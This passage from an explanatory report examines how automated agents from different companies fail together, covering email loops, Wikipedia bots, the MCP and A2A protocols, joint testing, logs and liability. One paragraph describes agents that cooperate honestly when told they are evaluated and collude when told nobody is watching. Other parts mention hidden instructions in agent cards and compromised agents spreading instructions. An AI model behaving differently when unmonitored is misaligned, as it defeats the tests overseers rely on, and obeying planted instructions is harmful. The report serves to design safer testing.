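Suppose Priya and Tom both turn on automatic holiday replies. A last message from Priya reaches Tom's account, and his program replies that he is away. Her program answers that reply, his answers hers, and so on. Each message produces one more, so the feedback gain is 1 and the exchange neither grows nor dies out. If each program sent two replies to every message, ten rounds would turn one message into 1,024.

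Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, set out an internet standard with several defences:

- An automatic reply should carry the label "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" in its header, and other programs should not answer a message with that label.
- A holiday program should not send the same reply to the same person more than once in several days. The suggested default is seven.
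- An automatic reply can leave its return address empty, and programs must not respond to an empty address.

One program that follows the standard is enough to stop the loop. If Tom's program ignores labels and answers everything, Priya's still stops after one reply because of the seven-day limit. This makes the standard much easier to adopt than car radios, which are useful only when both cars have them.

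Mail servers can also pass a single message around in a loop, for example when two accounts forward to each other. Each server adds a "Received" line to the message, so a server can detect the loop by counting the lines. In the main standard for mail delivery, Klensin (2008) recommends a high threshold, normally at least 100 lines, and calls the method effective but "rarely optimal". The method depends on every server leaving the lines in place. Cisco tells customers that its mail gateway stops a message at 100 lines, and warns that removing the lines is a common cause of runaway loops.

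Counting lines wouldn't have helped Priya and Tom, because each reply is a new message and its count starts again from zero.

### Did Wikipedia's bots really fight?

Volunteers on Wikipedia run programs called bots that repair links, correct spelling and remove vandalism. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) examined all edits in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. They counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version.

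On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. The average for bots was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German. But bots make far more edits than people, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts. The researchers concluded that well-meant bots could end up in "continuous disagreement", sometimes for years, probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

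Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, replied that most of these reverts were not fights. When someone renames an article, a bot updates the redirects from its old titles. If another person changes the name back, a second bot updates the redirects again. The second bot has reverted the first, but both did what editors wanted them to do.

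Geiger and Halfaker found 561,936 reverts between bots in Wikipedia articles in seven languages, over a longer period than the first study. Redirects and links between language editions accounted for 95.8% of them. About 1.5% belonged to exchanges in which two bots made more than two reverts on the same article. The researchers estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflicts.

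Both researchers had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, so they may have been inclined to defend the site. But they published their code and samples of the edits, and their explanation of the redirects is convincing. Tsvetkova and colleagues had also noticed that most of the disagreement concerned links between language editions, and thought this disagreement had ended by the time they published.

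A few of the fights were real. In one that lasted from April 2010 to October 2012, Mathbot kept writing links in a long form and FrescoBot kept shortening them, with 41 reverts on one article. The dispute meets all three parts of the test for an interaction failure, although readers would have seen no difference on the page.

In July 2016, CyberBot II and AnomieBOT reverted each other 396 times across 15 articles. CyberBot II had a bug that deleted parts of references, and AnomieBOT kept putting them back. This case fails the third question, although it looks more like a fight, because without AnomieBOT the references would have stayed broken.

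Both disputes ended after people noticed them and told a bot's owner. This was possible because Wikipedia requires bots to get approval for a specific task, makes owners respond to complaints, lets administrators block faulty bots and lets anyone read the edit history. The dispute over links still lasted more than two years, probably because it did so little harm that nobody looked.

### Connecting an agent to its tools

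The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data such as a calendar or a stock list. The project announced its latest version on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now contains the protocol version, the name and abilities of the program making the request, and the requested action, such as using a particular tool with particular inputs.

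A program can give itself any name, so the name proves little. Access normally depends on a token, a digital pass issued by an authorisation server. According to Model Context Protocol, a now-stable extension lets a company decide centrally which tools its employees' agents can reach.

A tool can also require a missing detail or a confirmation before it continues. It returns "input required", and the agent repeats the request with that input. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to check with the user before creating a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data.

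The tool's name now appears in the request's header, so a company's gateway needs to read only the header to limit how often agents use that tool. This makes the gateway a convenient place to apply the rate limits and pauses described earlier.

The MCP project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software libraries, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure at over 400 million. MCP is clearly in wide use, although these figures don't show how many users it has, because automated systems download the same library repeatedly.

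### Connecting agents to each other

Agent2Agent (A2A) covers what MCP mostly leaves out, which is how one company's agent gives work to another's. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, describes four main objects:

- An agent card lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. It sits at a standard web address.
- A task is a piece of work with its own ID and a current state, such as "working", "input required" or "completed".
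- A message contains text, files, links or structured data.
- An artifact is what the task produces, such as a report or an order confirmation.

Under the protocol, a company can see the other agent's card and the task's progress, but not the agent's model, memory, tools or plan. Competitors would probably refuse to connect their agents if they had to reveal these details.

An agent first identifies itself through its card. An attacker can copy a trusted company's card and change only the address, which sends all the work to the attacker. To prevent this, a company can sign its card digitally. As Ghumare explains, a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key's owner signed it, but the other company still has to decide whether to trust that owner. A card can also contain hidden instructions to the agent that reads it, and signing the card doesn't make them safe.

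If an agent needs a password or approval, it can put the task in a state called "authorisation required". The agent that assigned the task may answer, refuse or pass the request up to whoever assigned the work to that agent. The password should travel by a separate route, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read it. An agent also can't assume that an approval covers later messages in the same task.

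Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. The first stable version came out in March 2026. In August A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation says it began in December 2025 with contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. The foundation already hosted MCP and now hosts both protocols, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported, but they remain separate projects.

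The number of companies that use A2A is hard to determine. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts over 150 supporters. But API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found only 65 organisations that publish an agent card, and a program that follows the standard could read the cards of only ten. Private agents don't need a public card, so this undercounts use. Still, an outside agent could have reached very few companies through public cards.

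The clearest example of rivals' products using A2A together is on phones. Huawei's assistant, Celia, uses it to hand tasks to agents inside other companies' apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect with such assistants, for messages and calls. The foundation promotes A2A and gives no figures for how often these exchanges fail.

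### Paying and shopping

A2A doesn't handle payment. Google Cloud and PayPal are adding it through the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Shopping and selling agents communicate over A2A, and AP2 authorises the payment. The version of AP2 that Google published in September 2025 used signed documents called mandates. An intent mandate sets conditions, such as a maximum price, for purchases made when the buyer isn't there to approve them. A cart mandate records the buyer's approval of exact items at an exact total. A payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part.

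OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol that month, at first for purchases inside ChatGPT. Its checkout messages list the items, delivery options and total, and the shop gets a payment token that works only for that shop and only up to a set amount. In January 2026 Google and Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol, which also covers finding products and help after a sale.

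These protocols cover how to prove that a buyer agreed to pay in much more detail than what happens when two agents misunderstand each other. That is natural, because someone has to bear the cost of a disputed payment and banks have long experience with such disputes.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a chain of clinics needs 50 cases of gloves, each containing ten boxes. A manager lets the chain's agent spend up to $4,500. If all goes well, the purchase might look like this:

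1. The clinic's agent checks the stock list through MCP.
2. It reads a wholesaler's agent card and verifies the signature.
3. It sends an A2A message asking for 50 units by Friday. The wholesaler's agent opens a task and marks it "working".
4. The wholesaler's agent checks its own stock through MCP and quotes a price.
5. The clinic's agent accepts and pays using an AP2 intent mandate, which the manager signed earlier.
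6. The wholesaler's agent returns an order confirmation and marks the task "completed".

The first possible problem is that the clinic uses "unit" to mean a case, while the wholesaler uses it to mean a single $8 box. The wholesaler therefore charges $400 and sends a tenth of the gloves the clinic wanted. A2A can transmit the number and the word, but Ghumare notes that it doesn't even define what an agent's listed skills mean. The $4,500 spending limit doesn't help, since the charge is well below it. A spending limit would catch the opposite mistake, in which a clinic that wanted 50 boxes for about $400 is billed for 50 cases.

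The manager's permission could also go out of date. Suppose the manager finds 30 cases in a storeroom while the agents are still bargaining, and cuts the limit to $2,000. The agent already holds a signed mandate for $4,500. The signature proves the manager once approved that amount, but not that the approval still stands. As with the hardware buyer described earlier, the agent should check the limit again before it pays. A short expiry on the mandate would also help.

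The agents could also end up waiting for each other. The wholesaler's agent needs a purchase-order number before it can issue an invoice, so it changes the task to "input required". The clinic's accounting software won't create a number until it has an invoice. Both companies can easily see this deadlock because A2A lets them read the task's state, but the protocol doesn't specify which side should yield.

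Finally, the agents could keep passing the order back and forth. The wholesaler has no gloves, so its agent passes the order to a distributor, whose agent sends every order below $5,000 to the wholesaler. Each hand-off can create a new task with a new ID. The requesting agent may include the IDs of an earlier task and conversation in its message, but Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a technical reference for A2A messages, describes both as optional. The wholesaler's agent may therefore treat each return as a new order, just as each holiday reply looked like a new message. The clinic sees only that its task is "working".

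### What would prevent these failures

Most of the safeguards that this purchase needs exist in some form, but often for a narrower purpose:

| Safeguard | What MCP or A2A provides | What the companies must still agree |
|---|---|---|
| Marking automated messages | A2A connects programs, but labels the requesting side "user" | How to show whether a person wrote or approved a message |
| Hop limit | None in Ghumare's guide | A count that every agent passes on |
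| Time-out | 10 to 30 seconds for delivering a notification | How long a whole task may wait |
| Tie-breaking | The agent that accepts a task controls its state | What happens when two tasks conflict |
| Confirmation | Both protocols can pause for an answer | Which steps need one, and whether to recheck limits |
| Cancellation | A request to cancel an unfinished task | Who cancels work already passed to others |

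Labeling an agent as software matters most where agents use channels meant for people, such as email or a shop's customer-service chat. A company that knows it is dealing with a program can ask it for an exact quantity in boxes and limit repeated requests. But the label must be accurate, and an agent's owner has a reason to remove it if it leads to worse prices.

The hop limit could be much lower than email's 100. An ordinary purchase shouldn't need to pass through many companies, and each hop may involve paid work by a language model. The limit of five suggested earlier for the parcel claim would also stop the glove order, but it wouldn't limit how many agents each agent can pass the job to. If every agent gives the job to two others, five levels produce 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 new tasks, and ten levels produce 2,046. So the original request also needs a total budget for tasks or money,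 which agents divide among themselves when they pass work on.

By default, an agent that sends an A2A message waits until the task finishes or needs input. Ghumare warns that a long job can therefore time out at a gateway between the two companies. The clinic's agent might treat the time-out as a failure and order again while the first order is still in progress. A2A also allows duplicate completion notices, so software that pays when a notice arrives should first check the task's ID to avoid paying twice.

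Tie-breaking is easy within one task, because one agent requests the work and the other controls the task's state. But suppose the gloves arrive damaged, and the clinic's agent opens a task for a refund just as the wholesaler's agent opens one for a replacement. If each accepts the other's request, the clinic gets both a refund and new gloves. The companies could copy the aircraft rule and have the agent with the higher ID withdraw its request, as long as both agents recognise that the two tasks concern the same order.

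Confirming the order before payment would catch several of these mistakes. The clinic's agent could send back "50 cases, 500 boxes, 50,000 gloves, at most $4,500, approved at 10:42" and ask the wholesaler to agree to every figure. This will achieve little if both agents are built to accept anything plausible, so ordinary software should compare the quantities and check the current limit.

Cancelling an order is also difficult once another company is involved. If the manager cancels, the wholesaler's agent can stop its own task, but the distributor may already be packing gloves. The clinic can't cancel the distributor's task because it doesn't know the task exists. The wholesaler would have to pass on the cancellation and report what it couldn't undo. Ghumare's guide describes no rule that requires this.

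### One standard or several

Companies have a strong reason to agree on a shared protocol. Without one, every pair has to build its own connection, so twenty companies would need up to 190, while a common standard requires each company to connect only once. Some of the field is moving that way. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, for example, merged into its rival A2A in August 2025.

Shopping protocols are even more divided. A shop that wants to reach customers of both ChatGPT and Google may have to support two protocols. If "cancel" means "don't send" in one and "refund after delivery" in the other, software that translates between them can cause the misunderstandings a standard is meant to prevent.

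A single standard can also split into incompatible versions. A2A's first stable release changed the message format so much that software written for the previous version couldn't read it. An agent can advertise both versions only if its owner sets that up. The official JavaScript library didn't fully support the new version until four months after its release. This may explain some of the 55 agent cards that API Evangelist found unreadable.

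The US government has so far encouraged standards instead of writing one. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security. In January NIST had requested comments on securing agents, and in February it also published a concept paper on identifying agents and controlling what they may do. NIST used both documents to gather opinions and set no requirements in them. They focused on security and identity, so a rule for what two honest agents should do when each is waiting for the other would have to come from elsewhere.

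The drawback of a shared protocol is that a flaw in it can affect everyone who uses it. MCP's July release fixed one such flaw. An agent may deal with several authorisation servers, and a malicious one could trick it into handing over a login code meant for another. Agents must now check which server issued a code before they use it. A developer could have followed the earlier rules correctly without including this check. The project's announcement doesn't mention any attack that exploited the flaw.

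A shared standard also makes such a gap easier to close, because the project can publish one correction for everybody. But each company still has to install it, and features retired from MCP keep working for at least twelve months to give companies time to change. A2A has official libraries in six programming languages, so a coding mistake in one need not affect agents that use the others, though a mistake in the specification would affect all six.

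## Joint testing and shared incident records

Two companies' agents can follow the same protocol and still behave badly together. Running both in one test is the direct way to find out whether they do. If something still goes wrong later, investigators need both companies' records to work out why.

### What existing tests put together

Several industries already hold large tests, but few of them let rivals' systems react to each other:

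| Test | What runs together | Effects between rivals it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| European trading algorithms | One firm's algorithm and an exchange's system | None |
| US backup sites | Scripted orders from many firms to many markets | Connection and capacity problems |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Two simulated aircraft | Clashing manoeuvres |
| Drone flight planning | Several companies' planning software | Conflicting flight plans |

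An investment firm in the European Union must check its trading algorithm against an exchange's system before first using it and before each material update. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016) limits this check to whether the algorithm interacts properly with the order-matching software and processes the exchange's data correctly. The firm must also make sure the algorithm doesn't contribute to disorderly trading, which depends partly on how other firms' programs respond. But it can test for that in its own environment, without any rival's program present.

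The EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2021), asked firms and exchanges how well the rules worked. Most were fairly satisfied, and some pointed out that markets had coped with the turmoil of early 2020. Others complained that exchanges' test systems were good only for checking connections, testing simple algorithms and running some stress tests. A replay of old data can't reveal a feedback loop, and one respondent wanted exchanges to stop relying on replays and let algorithms interact with other algorithms.

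The exchanges told ESMA that only a firm can vouch for its own algorithm. The firms replied that exchanges are best placed to recreate real trading conditions. Both arguments are reasonable, but together they leave nobody responsible for testing two firms' algorithms against each other. Some firms had to build special versions of their software to pass certification, so the exchange never tested the version they traded with.

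The US test is much larger. The Code of Federal Regulations' *SCI entity business continuity and disaster recovery plans testing requirements* requires exchanges and other critical market systems to test their disaster plans with selected members at least once a year, and to coordinate those tests across the industry. The trade association SIFMA runs an exercise each October, described in its *Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test*. In 2025, about 100 securities firms and more than 80 market organisations took part. The firms sent test orders from their backup sites over about 1,100 connections, and about 98% of the test transactions succeeded.

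Because the participants follow scripts, the test can't show how one firm's trading program would react to another's. It might reveal a system that fails when everyone reconnects at once, as happened after the Amazon outage. It also shows that nearly 200 organisations, many of them competitors, can test together on a Saturday morning.

Aviation comes closer to testing interaction. Engineers use radar recordings to build an encounter model, which describes how likely aircraft are to meet at various speeds, heights and angles. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that the model must capture how these quantities depend on each other, because combining speeds and heights at random would produce encounters that never happen in real flight. Engineers then draw pairs of aircraft from the model and simulate what the collision-avoidance software would do.

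MIT Lincoln Laboratory used 500,000 such encounters to study version 7.1 of TCAS, the system that tells one pilot to climb and the other to descend. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* used close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours to assess a proposed change to ACAS Xa, TCAS's successor. Engineers can also run the old and new systems through the same encounters. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the newer family of systems had 17% to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS.

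Because every manufacturer follows the same detailed specification, one pair of units in these simulations can represent units from any two manufacturers, unless one of them has introduced a bug. The results still depend on assumptions about pilots, some of whom won't follow the system's instructions, as happened at Überlingen.

Drone companies write their own planning software, so they have to test their products together. InterUSS, the open-source project behind the shared discovery service, publishes automated tests for this. The test program has one company's system plan a flight, has another's plan a conflicting one, and checks that the second system respects the first flight. Of the four regimes, this is the best model for LLM agents, because the test needs only the systems' responses and companies can keep their code secret. However, the tests cover only conflicts that someone anticipated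 and wrote a test for.

### Robotaxis could start with a small test

Waymo, Tesla and Zoox have not announced any joint tests of their cars, and no US rule appears to require them. The companies may have run such tests privately, but the standoffs in Austin suggest that any such testing didn't cover narrow streets very well.

Each company could learn something about the others' systems on its own. A Waymo records any Cybercab it meets, and with enough recordings Waymo's engineers could build a simulated Cybercab. The simulation would go out of date whenever Tesla updated its software. It would also be least reliable in the unusual situations where cars get stuck, because Waymo would have few recordings of those situations.

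A first joint test needn't be large to find common failures. In the earlier model of two very cautious cars, about one standoff in seven lasted more than 20 rounds. If the companies staged 20 meetings on a closed street, they would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one that long. Showing that a failure is rare would take many more meetings.

### What it costs to test every pair

If six vendors each have three versions of their software in use, there are 15 pairs of vendors and 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of versions for each pair, or 135 cross-vendor combinations in total.

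Now suppose that a pair fails with probability *p* in each encounter, independently of the others. The chance of *N* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence after a perfect run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*. A hundred encounters without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 failure-free encounters for each pair, or 4.05 million for all 135 pairs.

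Running all 4.05 million encounters on a single test track, at five minutes each, would take more than 38 years. Software agents are much cheaper to test. If each simulated encounter cost 10 cents in computing, the whole set would cost $405,000, which six large companies could easily afford. If each encounter were a long negotiation that cost $5, the total would be about $20 million.

Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, rival robotaxis that met 1,000 times a day in a city would get stuck about once every ten days. A single failure during the test would raise the number of encounters needed for the same bound from 30,000 to about 47,000.

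Testing pairs also misses failures that involve more participants. The October standoff in Austin involved three companies' cars. With six vendors, there are 540 ways to combine versions from three different vendors, and testing them all would take 16.2 million encounters. Testing pairs would not have revealed the insurance cycle, in which thousands of shopping agents moved together.

### Cheaper ways to test

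Companies can reduce the number of encounters considerably if they accept some extra risk:

| Method | Encounters | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test every pair | 4,050,000 | Failures among three or more |
| Test each version against one reference system | 540,000 | Two versions that work with the reference but not with each other |
| Allow one live version per vendor | 450,000 | Versions that customers haven't updated |
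| Test only the hardest 1% of encounters | 40,500 | Failures in encounters that looked easy |
| Sample all pairs as they meet in real use | 30,000 | One bad pair among many good ones |

The fourth method saves the most testing while still giving a separate result for each pair. If failures occur only in a known 1% of meetings, such as those on narrow streets without openings, then showing that the failure rate in that group is below 1 in 100 puts the overall rate below 1 in 10,000. Each pair then needs only 300 encounters. Aviation gets much of its efficiency this way, since two aircraft that never come close don't need a simulation. The method is hard to apply to LLM agents because nobody yet knows which 1% of meetings to choose.

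The last method is very cheap, but it can miss a pair of systems with a high failure rate. Suppose one pair accounts for 1% of all meetings and fails once in every 1,000 of them. It would get 300 of the 30,000 test encounters, with a 74% chance of no failures in those 300. The companies would correctly conclude that failures were rare on average, but customers of those two vendors would face ten times the failure rate that the test was meant to rule out.

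Testers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. *Adaptive Stress Testing* uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to look for the most likely ways a simulated system could fail. This should find problems much faster than testing random encounters. However, a search that finds no failures doesn't give a bound like 3/*N*, because it doesn't sample encounters as they occur in real life.

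The best way to reduce the cost of joint testing may be to agree on rules first. If all six vendors used one published rule for giving way, they could test that rule thoroughly, as aviation does, and then run a much smaller test of each company's version.

### How updates make a result expire

Each new version needs testing against the 15 versions that the other five vendors have in use, which takes 450,000 encounters at the full rate. If all six vendors released one update a month, they would need 2.7 million encounters a month. Testing only the hardest 1% would take 4,500 encounters per update, which is practical.

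The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the regulator ESMA, gives examples of changes big enough to require a new test, such as new rules for choosing a price, a new data supplier or retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

ESMA's examples don't include a change in a competitor's program. In the earlier example of two trading programs, B's update turned a harmless loop into a growing one. B's vendor would have had to retest, but probably only its own program. A's vendor would have had no obvious reason to test again.

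LLM agents make joint testing harder because their behaviour can change without a new release. A model provider may update the model, or an owner may edit the instructions. In the pricing experiments, changing a few lines in a prompt changed how much two agents charged. A joint test result should list the model and instructions used on each side, and companies should treat it as expired once any of these changes.

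Limits on new software reduce the harm from problems that testing misses. A European firm has to cap a new algorithm's positions and the number of products and exchanges it can trade, in addition to the order limits described earlier. In their 2025 guide to agents inside one organisation, Reid and colleagues similarly recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. For example, a company could restrict its agent to small orders with one rival's agent for a month before raising the limit.

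### Joint evaluations of LLM agents

Several evaluations of LLM agents have been joint only in that several organisations did the testing. In July 2025 an international network of government AI safety institutes reported on an exercise in which institutes from several countries tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. The exchange set an important precedent for cooperation between rivals, but they tested each model separately, so the tests couldn't have revealed failures that arise when models interact.

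In August 2025, Google's Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, held a chess tournament between AI models from several companies. It later added poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing. The matches show that a neutral host can run competitors' models together. But a chess player wins by beating the other, so we can learn little from the results about interactions that could harm both sides.

The Concordia contest came closer to the problem. Researchers invited people to design LLM agents, then placed the agents in simulated social situations, such as haggling, with agents they hadn't encountered before. The results, published in 2025, showed large gaps in the agents' ability to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The agents were contest entries, though, not products companies had deployed.

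There seems to be no published test in which several companies entered their working business agents and looked for harm caused by the combination.

Reid and colleagues explain that a company can't fill this gap alone because it can't inspect a competitor's agent or copy it into its own test environment. It can build imitations, perhaps from copies of its own agent, but the results then depend on guesses about how the other company designed and configured the real one. Some failures also occur only between parties with truly different goals. A company that plays both buyer and seller knows what each side wants, so it may never discover how its agent reacts to a seller that is hiding something.

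One proposal is a permanent shared test environment that companies would have to use to join a marketplace or similar arrangement. Tests would need to run for long periods, because some failures appear only after many exchanges, and every participant would see the results. Companies would also plant a deliberately compromised agent to see how far its instructions spread. Several groups are already developing such environments.

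An agent might behave better in the test than in real use. To check for this, Reid and colleagues suggest changing only what the agent's instructions say about its situation, for example by telling it in one run that it is being evaluated and in another that nobody is monitoring it. If it cooperates honestly in the first run and colludes in the second, the test results can't be trusted.

### What the 2010 crash did for record-keeping

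Even a good testing programme will miss some failures, which investigators then have to reconstruct. After the Flash Crash, which lasted minutes, US regulators had to assemble records from many exchanges and firms. They published preliminary findings after 12 days and a full account on 30 September 2010, almost five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

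In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. It tracks each order for a US-listed share or option from when a broker receives it through every change, cancellation and trade. Investigators can therefore see who withdrew offers to buy, which the E-mini study's records of completed trades couldn't show.

The audit trail doesn't cover futures such as the E-mini, where the 2010 crash started, so investigators of a similar crash would still have to combine two sets of records. The clocks may not agree closely enough either, since brokers' clocks can differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, which is long enough for fast programs to react to each other several times.

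Running the trail cost roughly $250 million a year by 2024. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan to divide the cost equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker in each trade, but exchanges could pass their share on to brokers. A brokers' association and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the plan, partly because the SEC hadn't justified potentially making brokers pay the whole cost.

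Critics also objected on privacy grounds to a government-ordered database of ordinary investors' trades, and in February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to submit individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. A central record of everything companies' AI agents did would face the same objections, and it would contain business messages as well as orders.

### What robotaxi companies have to report

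US robotaxi companies send reports to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, only after a crash. Under the version of the rules that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that cause a death, send someone to hospital or set off an air bag. Less serious crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage go into a monthly report.

A standoff without contact is not a crash, however long it lasts, so the October standoff in Austin wouldn't have required a federal report from any of the three companies. The most useful change for interaction failures between robotaxis would be to require a report whenever a car blocks a road for more than a few minutes. California's motor vehicle department proposed something similar in 2025 in draft rules that would make companies report immobilised vehicles.

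The report should also name any other automated car involved and give each car's software version. Companies could then match their reports and count how often each combination of versions got stuck. Even crashes between automated cars from different companies are now hard to find in the federal reports.

Aviation investigators have much better records. At Überlingen they could combine radar data, radio recordings and both aircraft's flight recorders to establish what each crew and each TCAS unit did, often to the second. They also had the legal authority to collect all of it, whereas no robotaxi company can demand a competitor's logs.

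### Joining two companies' logs

Reid and colleagues propose that each company keep a digitally signed log of what its own LLM agents did, which would be cheaper than a central database. A shared system for identifying agents would let investigators connect the companies' logs after an incident.

Consider the supplier from the earlier example, whose agent thought that a "deadline" of Friday was the day to send a part. The relevant entries might look like this:

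| | Buyer's log | Supplier's log |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | 7714 | 7714 |
| Message fingerprint | c41f | c41f |
| "Deadline" field | Friday | Friday |
| What the agent took it to mean | Part arrives on Friday | Part leaves on Friday |

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the message, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the message. Here the codes match, so both agents had the same text, and investigators can rule out a transmission error or a later alteration. The last row contains the cause. Companies often log only what an agent received and did, but Reid and colleagues recommend also recording what it inferred.

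A signature shows that a company has committed itself to a record, but not that the record is true. If the supplier's agent never sent the part, the supplier could still sign an entry recording that it did, though the buyer's log would at least show that nothing arrived. An agent's written explanation of what it inferred may also be inaccurate, so investigators should check it against what the agent did next.

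Reid and colleagues also want companies to label data with its origin and keep the label attached when they share the data. If a malicious instruction from a public forum reached a purchasing agent through three other companies' agents, the label would point back to the forum. Without the label, each company might see only a strange request from a trusted partner.

Separate logs help only if people know an incident has happened. The buyer of the late part might complain, and the supplier might apologise and move on. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that companies in a shared system be required to tell each other about failures. A marketplace that received 50 complaints about late parts could then notice that every one involved the same two kinds of agent.

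### Who is responsible when both systems worked

A company may argue that it isn't liable because its system met its specification. That defence is often weak, because the specification might have omitted a danger that a careful company would have foreseen. Each documented standoff or pricing loop makes it harder for a company to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

If the harm is a bad deal, the contract is the first place to look. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. A clinic whose agent ordered the wrong number of gloves couldn't get out of the purchase just because no human had approved it.

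Singapore's highest court decided a case of this kind in 2020. In April 2017 Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost its connection to outside market prices, and offers on its platform became very scarce. Its software began closing customers' borrowed positions. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed its own software with a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether to use when it had too little market data, and Quoine's software bought ether at that price, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

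The court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and intended when writing the program, since the program couldn't know that a price was a mistake. It found no sign that the programmer meant to exploit an error, and it held that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades. Quoine's own fault started the trouble, so the interaction between the systems wasn't the only cause. But the case suggests that a company should write down why it chose a fallback rule, because a court may ask years later.

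Injuries and property damage raise the separate problem of dividing the blame, which courts often do by assigning each party a percentage. In the example of two trading programs, however, the feedback gain was 1.5 × 0.8, and the loop would have disappeared if either factor had been removed. There is no natural way to split that product between the two companies. A court could still ask which company had more warning or could have prevented the harm more cheaply, and shared test results would be good evidence on both questions.

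The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with part of this. It treats software as a product and applies to products put on sale after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can argue about their shares afterwards. The directive covers harm to individuals, so it wouldn't help a business that lost money because its agent misunderstood a supplier's agent.

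Under European trading rules, an investment firm remains fully responsible for an algorithm even if it bought the software from someone else, as ESMA repeated in its 2026 briefing. This rule prevents a firm and its supplier from blaming each other, but it doesn't settle a dispute between two firms whose algorithms destabilised a market together.

### What competitors can share without breaking antitrust law

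A joint test requires competitors to meet, exchange information and perhaps agree to change their products. US antitrust law doesn't ban this outright. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint safety standard or research project against any harm to competition. Under a 1984 law, companies that notify the government of a joint research project also don't have to pay the usual triple damages if they lose an antitrust suit over it.

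Companies do have reason to be careful, because cooperation on safety can become an agreement to do less. In 1969, for example, the US government sued the big American carmakers for using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies had agreed not to compete to be first with better equipment. They settled without admitting wrongdoing.

AI companies' position became more awkward on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The suit alleges that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam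 Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, so it doesn't directly threaten a test of whether two companies' agents can exchange an order correctly. It would be much riskier if the companies all promised to delay their next models until they passed a joint test, because that would limit what they sell. Sharing the results and letting each company decide for itself what to release would be safer.

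They can also limit what they exchange. A neutral organisation could run the agents and tell the companies which combinations failed, without revealing anyone's customers, costs or future plans. SIFMA already publishes combined results from its annual test without disclosing how individual firms performed. In agent tests, each company would also need to know about its own failures and which competitor's version was involved in order to fix them.

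Joint testing is hardest for pricing programs. Testing whether two of them push prices up together means observing how each responds to the other, and competitors shouldn't exchange that information. A regulator could run the test instead, but it would need access to both programs and would have to keep the results from the sellers. A seller that learned how its rival's program responds to price cuts could use the information to keep prices high.
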